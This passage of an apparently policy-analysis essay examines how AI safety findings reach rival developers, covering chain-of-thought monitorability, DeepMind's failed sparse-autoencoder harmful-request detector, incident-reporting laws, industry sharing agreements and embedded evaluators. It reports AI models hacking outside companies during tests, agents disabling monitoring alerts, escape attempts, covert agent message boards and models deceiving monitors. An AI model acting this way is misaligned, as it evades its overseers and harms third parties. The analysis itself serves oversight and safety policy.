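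Preventing these accidents won't be enough to keep models' reasoning informative. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first OpenAI model to come with a score for how well it could deliberately control its reasoning. Reasoning models almost always failed at this, which OpenAI considered encouraging. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can both increase this control. Better base models and some design changes also let models do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures are imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

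### A published dead end

If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need to examine its internal activity more. One of the main techniques for this is the sparse autoencoder, which is meant to break that activity down into concepts a person can understand. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team published evidence that sparse autoencoders performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical safety task.

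At each step, a language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate this list as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

b is a fixed starting point, each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. There may be many thousands of patterns, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero at any given step. Researchers hope each pattern will match a recognisable concept, such as "the user wants to hurt someone", so that they could watch for that concept even if the model never wrote it down.

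Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote that the high cost of training a comprehensive set of these tools had limited research outside industry. They released a free set called Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of two of Google's small open models and some layers of a larger one.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, comparing them with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. It learns its weights from labelled examples, so it needs no list of concepts.

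The team trained its detectors on 4,046 requests, some harmful and some innocent. To make the task harder, it disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also made some dangerous-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The final test used 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not used in training.

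The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single pattern from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 patterns did well on new requests of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also ran a linear probe on the autoencoder's approximation of x instead of x itself. This probe did worse on the unfamiliar requests too, which suggests the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent. The autoencoders did help the researchers find flaws in their data, such as differences in formatting that gave away which requests were harmful.

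DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and explore other ways of understanding models. The team didn't think one failed test would have justified the change, but other studies had also found the technique disappointing, and few had found a practical task where it clearly beat simpler methods. It still didn't consider the technique useless. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one of the other studies, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the technique's apparent advantages with simpler tools. That study and DeepMind's are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

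The field as a whole kept working on sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have introduced new versions and applied them to frontier models, while negative results have continued to accumulate. In their own test on artificial data whose true features they knew, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

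Researchers who kept working on the technique didn't necessarily ignore DeepMind's warning. Smith and colleagues had encouraged work on the technique's limitations, and a better version might still succeed. Some teams may also have changed their plans without announcing it. The continued research shows only that publishing a failure doesn't end work in a field. Most drug companies in Krieger's study likewise carried on after a competitor's drug had failed.

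Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind released their results as informal research notes because they didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. If researchers need a polished paper before they can report a failed technique, many failures will probably go unreported. The company was reportedly delaying strategically important papers around this time, but that policy evidently didn't stop its researchers from publishing this setback.

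### What silence would have cost a rival

If DeepMind had kept its results private, a rival might have wasted much work. Suppose six researchers spend eight months, or four person-years, building a monitor from sparse autoencoders before comparing it with a linear probe. A published failure gives them a reason to run the comparison first. If that takes all six of them a month and the technique fails, they save three and a half person-years.

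The greater danger is that the rival never makes the right comparison and relies on the weaker monitor. DeepMind's detector with about 20 patterns passed an ordinary test on familiar kinds of request, so a rival that ran only that test could have concluded that its monitor worked. Suppose customers send 10,000 disguised harmful requests a month, and the linear probe misses 2% of them while the weaker monitor misses 10%. The rival would miss 1,000 requests a month instead of 200, and its tests would not reveal the problem.

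If DeepMind had stayed silent, rivals would probably have lost much less than this, because Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion and outsiders could run their own tests with Gemma Scope. Rivals would have had fewer ways to learn of the failure if DeepMind had developed the technique privately and tested it only on unreleased models.

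## Whether incident-reporting laws bring findings to rivals

Google DeepMind chose to publish its setback, but some laws require developers to report certain incidents. California and the European Union already have such laws, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the four requires officials to pass a report on to other developers. The state laws also define an incident so narrowly that the 2026 break-ins probably don't qualify.

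### The four laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of three state incident-reporting laws. It took effect on January 1, 2026, as CalMatters (2025) had said it would. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm summary, describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

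In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it is bound by Article 55 but not by the Code's deadlines.

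| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What event counts | A "critical safety incident" | Same | Same | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
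| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What is confidential | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | Same | Same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
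| What comes out, and when | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from January 2028 | Anonymised annual summary by January 2029 | No comparable summary required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

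All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Illinois penalties cited are from the General Assembly's engrossed bill, which preceded the final Act.

The states' penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer with a frontier model must also report incidents but faces no penalty under these provisions for failing to do so.

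Even for large developers, the state penalties are too small to change many decisions. In an earlier example, disclosure cost a developer $10 million and exposure cost $30 million, so silence was cheaper if the chance of exposure was below 33%. If exposure also brought a $1 million penalty, that threshold would fall only to 32%. The maximum European fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would lower the threshold to below 2%. A confidential report to a regulator should cost a developer much less than a public announcement, which is the best argument for keeping reports confidential.

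The federal government could still displace the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, but overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois.

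All three state laws have a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. Only New York would still require a copy of each report. If Congress or a federal agency created such a rule, officials in California and Illinois could stop receiving reports from developers even if their states' laws were not repealed.

### Where a report goes

Suppose a developer discovers on January 20, 2027, that its model has been deceiving the company's monitors during ordinary internal work, and the deception is serious enough to require a report. The developer must tell New York and Illinois by January 23 and California by February 4.

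The states ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, but not what caused it or how it was fixed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

California's officials may then send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois has nearly the same rule. New York's office may send reports to any other government body and must consider telling the attorney general. None of the three states includes other developers among the recipients.

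It is less clear whether officials could warn rivals without giving them the report. The exemption from public-records requests lets California's officials refuse to hand over a report, but it doesn't expressly forbid a general warning. On a stricter reading, the Legislature listed the permitted recipients in order to exclude everyone else. The Legislature justifies confidentiality by saying that a public report could endanger people or hinder the response to an incident. A private warning to engineers at another developer would avoid much of that risk.

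Otherwise, the annual summary is a rival's first scheduled chance to learn anything. An incident reported to California in February 2027 should appear in the January 2028 summary, about 11 months later. New York's first summary is also due in January 2028, but Illinois has until January 2029. In an earlier example, a rival ran a hazardous trial every three months, each with a 20% chance of an incident. By January 2028, it would have run three trials, with a 49% chance of at least one incident.

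The summary will also be vague, because the law requires officials to anonymise and aggregate the reports. It might record that three models had deceived their monitors during the year. That could prompt a rival to search its own records, as OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to do, but the rival wouldn't know what the models had done or which kind of monitor had failed. With so few large developers, a technical description could reveal which company was involved, so officials may have to remove the details that rivals most need.

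New York and Illinois give their officials slightly more freedom. Unlike SB 53, their laws require the officials' annual reports to include any information the officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. An official could use this provision to explain a technical lesson without describing the incident behind it.

European reports are far more informative. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories to the Code must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. They must update the report every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. A rival's engineers would want roughly this information, but the reports go to the AI Office, which has no duty to pass any of it on.

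The Code could also help rivals hear about incidents that are already public, because it requires signatories to look for serious incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases. The main purpose is to find incidents involving their own models, but staff who search properly will come across other companies' incidents too.

### Other documents that rivals can read

The same laws also require developers to publish some documents, which may be more useful to rivals than the incident reports. Before a large developer releases a new model in California, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, which it can do in a system card. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

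From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit of large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state had required one. The auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the rules on safety frameworks and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. If an auditor found that a company had promised to keep its models' reasoning away from graders but hadn't checked whether it did, a rival could read about it and check its own graders.

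The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks and published assessments, but not the separate section on incident reports, so nobody has to audit the reports themselves. An auditor might still notice that a company had missed a critical safety incident, because companies must explain in their frameworks how they identify and respond to such incidents.

Rivals might also learn of findings from a developer's employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but it doesn't protect employees for warning someone at a rival company.

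### Four cases against the definitions

A "critical safety incident" in the three state laws is one of four things:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that the model learns in training), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
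4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

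The table shows how these definitions apply to Anthropic's and Google's break-ins, the accidental grading of models' reasoning, and a safety technique that fails in the laboratory.

| Case | Death or injury | Catastrophic harm | Deception of the developer | European definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins | None known | Far below the threshold | None reported; the models attacked outsiders | Arguable |
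| Gemini's break-ins | None known | Far below the threshold | None reported | Arguable |
| Accidental grading | None known | None known | None shown, though grading could teach it | Probably not covered |
| Failed technique | None | None | None | Not covered |

The break-ins come closest to qualifying as catastrophic harm. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, and the attacks did some harm to the targeted companies. A lawyer could argue that this harm, though small, came from a catastrophic risk that had begun to materialise. SB 53 supports this reading to some extent, because courts must interpret the law liberally in light of its purposes, one of which is to inform officials of emerging risks.

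The narrower reading seems more natural. If even a small harm from a cyberattack or a loss of control were enough, the Legislature would have had little reason to require death or injury when a developer loses control of a model. The size of the harm is also central to the definition of a catastrophic risk. But a cautious developer could report a break-in anyway, since the law doesn't prevent voluntary reports.

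The exception for tests covers only those designed to get a model to deceive its developer. Irregular designed its tests to measure hacking, so a model that deceived Anthropic's monitors during one of them could still have met the definition. The known break-ins fall outside the definition because they involved no injury, catastrophic damage or deception, not because they happened during tests.

The exception matters much more for bad test results. Claude Opus 5.5's escape attempts, for example, happened in experiments designed to see whether it would try to escape. Such results are among a developer's most useful findings, but they don't trigger an incident report.

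The incident in which OpenAI's agents weakened or switched off monitoring alerts may be the closest fit to the fourth kind among those that developers have published. California would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had used deception, nobody had designed the exercise to produce the deception, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether all three conditions are met, and outsiders can't see its reasoning if it decides not to report.

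European law is harder to apply to the break-ins. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, says the Code allows 15 days to report serious damage to property and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm BCLP adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. A model that guesses a password and enters a company's system has caused a breach, but whether the breach is serious is a matter of judgment. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open and gives companies some leeway.

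Lawyers could also argue about whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, which would seem to exempt the research model in Anthropic's third incident. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from the development of their most powerful models as well as from their use, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything that happened before release.

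Legal deadlines would not have brought the news of Anthropic's break-ins to rivals any sooner. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24 and published them on July 30. The five-day European deadline would have been July 29, but the report would have gone to officials rather than to rivals. California's deadline would have been August 8.

Google's case shows the effect of confidentiality more clearly. Google learned of Gemini's break-ins in late July, so even California's 15-day deadline would have required a report by about mid-August. Officials would have known a month before the public, but because the report would have been confidential, rivals would still have had to wait for The Wall Street Journal's coverage.

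Accidentally grading a model's reasoning falls outside the state definitions because the company made the mistake, and nobody has shown that a model used deception as a result. The companies disclosed it in other documents, such as the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. If a company had promised in its framework to keep the reasoning away from graders, the error might have broken California's rule that large developers must comply with their own frameworks, but breaking that rule doesn't create a duty to report an incident.

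The state laws could bring a failed technique to a rival's attention in one way. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, if a company's framework relies on filtering hacking manuals out of the training data, and the company drops the filter after finding that it doesn't work, it has to explain why. But a company that described its safeguards more generally, or abandoned the filter before putting it in the framework, wouldn't have to disclose the failure.

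Lawmakers didn't design SB 53 to capture every useful finding. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called an earlier draft, which had a threshold of 100 deaths, a "light-touch approach". The final law is a little stricter, but changing its definition of a critical safety incident would take new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

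### Filings and investigations

Outsiders can't use requests for the reports to find out how many incidents developers have reported to California. The first official figures should come in the summary covering 2026, which is due from January 2027. If the narrow reading of the law is correct, that summary could contain very few incidents, or none, even though four developers' models broke into other companies that year. Legislators might mistakenly conclude that little had gone wrong.

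The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so nobody has had to file an incident report under either. In Europe, OpenAI reported the German wiki episode to the Commission, but the public still learned about it from outside researchers, which shows that a filing can do little to inform rivals. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution, so it doesn't settle what the law requires.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Commission sent requests for information that month. Such requests can cover findings that don't qualify as serious incidents, because officials can ask for any information they need to assess compliance. But companies' answers are subject to the same confidentiality rules as their incident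 reports.

The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on September 30. The agency polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can investigate what developers told customers about safety without showing that anyone was injured. It sometimes publishes what it learns about an industry, as in its January 2025 staff report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. A similar report on safety findings could help rivals, but it would probably come many months after the events.

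An enforcement case could reveal more than an incident report. California's attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, and court documents are usually public. The complaint would have to describe what the developer failed to report. But this would be a slow and unreliable way to warn anyone, and a developer could settle or ask the court to seal the technical details.

### The case for wider duties

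SB 53 grew out of a June 2025 report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts the governor convened. The report recommended a system for reporting adverse events, like those for medicines and aircraft. The California Legislature adopted the idea and said such systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI. The 2026 break-ins happened before deployment, or at least outside it, so they are a strong argument for extending reporting to training, testing and internal use, even when nobody is hurt.

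Near misses are the most obvious addition to the states' definitions, which mostly exclude them. A developer can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report recommends coordinated reporting so that others can learn from individual findings.

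One model is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff since 1976. NASA removes details that could identify the person who filed each report, then publishes many of the reports and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations if they reported them within ten days. People therefore have a reason to report events that would otherwise stay hidden, and other pilots can read about them.

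Cybersecurity law provides a precedent for sharing information from incident reports with industry. A law Congress passed in 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. If a report concerns a continuing threat, federal officials must look for technical warning signs that they can anonymise and send to others at risk. Litigants can't use the report as evidence, but they can still obtain the underlying records.

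An incident-reporting law for AI might require officials to forward the cause of an incident to other developers within a month. In the example with a trial every three months, the rival would then receive the warning before its next trial instead of after three more. The warning would need to describe the fault, but it could omit the developer, the model and the commercial purpose of the training. For example, "Check whether graders can read the reasoning, including after another program has paraphrased it" would give the rival enough to act on.

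Failed techniques are less suitable for a compulsory rule, because researchers abandon ideas all the time and it is hard to say when an unpromising experiment becomes a failed safety technique. A narrower duty could cover safeguards that a developer has described in its framework or system card. If the developer later finds that one doesn't work, it would have to say so within a fixed period, even if it leaves the framework unchanged. This would correct information that rivals may already be relying on.

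### The case against wider duties

Too many reports could make the important ones harder to find. If developers had to report 30,000 incidents a year, in line with the tens of thousands that Mills's sources described, an agency would need about 17 full-time staff to spend an hour reading each report, or about 270 to spend two days investigating each one. It could probably find 17 people, but not 270 with the right expertise.

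It would help if developers grouped incidents by cause and filed one report for each weakness, stating how many incidents it had caused. They would then have an incentive to attribute very different incidents to the same weakness, so officials would need to inspect some of the records behind the reports.

Early reports can also be wrong. New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but Anthropic took about two months to correct its explanation of the break-ins. The European system handles this better than the state laws because it requires updates and a final report. Officials who forwarded a first warning to rivals would have to forward the corrections too.

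Companies may also write less candid reports if they expect others to read them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission has assured companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. In New York, the governor tried to reduce the threat of liability by letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what others did, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The final law also gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't stop victims who sue on other grounds from asking a developer for its copy of the report.

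Some loss of candour may be acceptable. Suppose that developers have ten serious incidents a year. They report eight of them to officials if the reports stay confidential, but only five if officials forward the lessons. Officials lose three reports, and rivals gain five warnings instead of none. Forwarding looks worthwhile in this case unless the three missing reports concern the worst hazards, which they might, because those are the incidents a company would most want to hide. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly AI developers would react.)

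Wider reporting duties could also discourage developers from looking for problems, as a duty to publish can. Legal protection for reports and compulsory searches of old records would reduce this effect. Forwarding details of a weakness could help attackers use it, so officials would need the power to delay or restrict some warnings.

New York could try some of this without a new law. Its office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". The comma makes the phrase ambiguous. It could mean both information about what happened after an incident and plans for sharing, or only plans for sharing information after an incident. Either reading gives the office some basis for asking developers how they would warn others, but it is less clear that the office could order them to give those warnings.

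The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, says the RAISE Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports". The amended text does expand access for government bodies, since New York's office can send reports to more of them than California's can. It will expand rivals' access only if the office writes a rule to do so. Even then, the rule would cover only incidents that meet the Act's narrow definition, unless the office also widened what developers must report.

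## Whether developers' own sharing agreements fill the gap

Developers can warn each other without a law requiring it, and six of them signed an agreement to exchange safety findings in March 2025, well before the first of the 2026 break-ins. The six included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models carried out the break-ins. But Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's public statement, and the testing firm Irregular passed the news to other developers. Neither the companies nor the Frontier Model Forum, which runs the exchange, appears to have said that the agreement also contributed.

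### What the six companies agreed

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit with operating revenue of about $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). A company can join if it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety and intends to contribute. The safety requirement makes developers with the worst safety practices the least likely to qualify, though they may have the most to learn from warnings.

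Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits it to three categories. Members can share vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. They can share threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate models and how. They can also share "capabilities of concern", meaning skills that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

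Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing tests and training a model to close a known safety gap. It says the arrangement also protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but doesn't explain how.

The limits on use are hard to enforce when a finding also has commercial value. Suppose a developer reports that a certain kind of programming task teaches models to cheat. A rival that removes those tasks from its training data gets a safer model that is probably also better at programming. A developer that foresees this may withhold the report.

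Antitrust law is probably less of an obstacle to developers warning each other than to developers making joint decisions. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies exchanging technical details of cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, because such details are very different from prices or business plans. A warning about a faulty sandbox seems similar to those exchanges. An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier, since it restricts what customers can buy.

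In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought no exemption was necessary. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told Congress that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export-control law. Without that guidance, company lawyers have a reason to approve sharing only the least controversial findings.

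### Which findings fit

The table applies the three categories to four kinds of finding.

| Finding | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several models | Yes | The Forum gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability |
| A model under test breaks into a real company | Partly | Hacking and autonomy are capabilities of concern, but an open internet connection is a flaw in the test environment |
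| Graders accidentally read a model's reasoning | Arguably | This may make the model less safe, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve attackers |
| A safety technique fails in the laboratory | Usually not | An abandoned technique isn't a flaw in a model, unless a safeguard in use depends on it |

The categories suit cases in which people misuse or attack models, but they fit less well when a model breaks the rules by itself or a company makes a mistake in training. The Forum argues that its narrow scope connects the specialists who work on each risk and spares them irrelevant reports. That is sensible, but the Forum could add a category for failures in training, testing and internal controls without inviting reports about everything else.

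A developer's willingness to report probably matters more than the agreement's wording. A developer that wanted to report a training accident could describe it as a weakness that compromises safety, and one that didn't could cite the Forum's examples as a reason not to, or say nothing.

### What members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

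The Forum gave no figures or examples of improvements in either update. Its claim may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and the Forum depends on its members for money. It could publish the number of warnings, the usual delay between discovering a hazard and sending a warning, and the share of recipients that changed something in response. None of these figures would help an attacker. In May, the Forum promised more lessons from the scheme over the coming months, but on September 10 the newest item in its news list was still the February update.

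The best documented use of the channel has an obvious commercial motive. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of theirs without permission. OpenAI confirmed taking part. American officials reportedly estimate that the practice costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Companies can evidently cooperate against a common competitor, but that is a poor guide to whether they will disclose failures when doing so would embarrass them or save their rivals money.

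OpenAI's GitHub incident is a harder test of the agreement, which did not work as its supporters would hope. The incident happened at least ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed it, yet Anthropic didn't search its own records until late July. Either OpenAI didn't tell Anthropic through the Forum, or it did and Anthropic didn't act.

### A private warning or a public one

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties. It also argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports do. This position has some merit, because a developer's lawyers will hesitate to approve a message to five rivals if a regulator could treat it as an admission that the developer should have filed a report.

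Lawmakers could address this by stating that a warning to other developers neither creates a duty to report nor satisfies one. Members would lose nothing by sharing, and they couldn't use the Forum to avoid telling officials. They would still risk private lawsuits and government enforcement. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

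The opposite worry is that a closed channel gives companies an excuse not to publish. But *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, suggests that managers might let safety research go to other developers when they wouldn't release it to the public, because the risk of bad publicity is lower. If so, a closed channel could warn more rivals than publication would. Suppose ten developers face the same hazard and six belong to the Forum. A member that shared 90% of its findings privately would warn an average of 4.5 rivals per finding. Publication would reach all nine rivals, so the member would have to publish half of its findings to match that average.

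That calculation leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. The UK AI Security Institute, whose July test may have been the clearest case of a warning that came too late, isn't a member of the Forum, and neither are evaluators such as Irregular or companies such as Hugging Face. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Members could also agree to publish each finding a fixed time after the private warning, unless publication would help attackers.

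### Testing each other's models

A developer can't withhold what a rival discovers about its model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in many tests. OpenAI found that Claude declined up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more errors.

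Both companies learned about weaknesses that their own tests might have missed. But each had access only to finished models, so neither could have discovered a faulty sandbox or a mistake in the other's training. According to Mint, the two have since discussed another deal to stress-test each other's models. Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competitors test one another's models before release. This would give earlier warnings, but it would still miss hazards that appear only during training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

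### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts can see more of a developer's work if they review its safety reports before publication. In October 2025, for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. OpenAI added to its report in response to Redwood's review of its training accidents. Such reviews make published findings more reliable, but the developer still decides which findings to write up.

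Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its records, could find things the company hasn't chosen to report. Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access".

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms under which a team of six independent evaluators works at Anthropic. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

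These terms should help the public more than they help rivals. Anthropic generally doesn't tell the evaluators how its models are designed, because they may also work for other companies. The METR team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR is also assessing OpenAI, so without these restrictions it could have passed warnings quickly between the two companies. But the restrictions protect trade secrets, and without them Anthropic might have given the team much less access. A narrow exception would let the team warn others of an urgent hazard without sharing commercial details.

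OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

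Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

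Access to a company's Slack may be especially useful for establishing what the company knew. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's might have noticed that its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, even though one of their teams had seen agents exchanging messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

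By the end of November, OpenAI's pilots were at most a few weeks old, too recent to show whether embedding helps rivals. A good early test would be whether the evaluators publish a hazard the developer hadn't disclosed, in enough detail for another company to check its own systems for it.

### How aviation gets pilots to report

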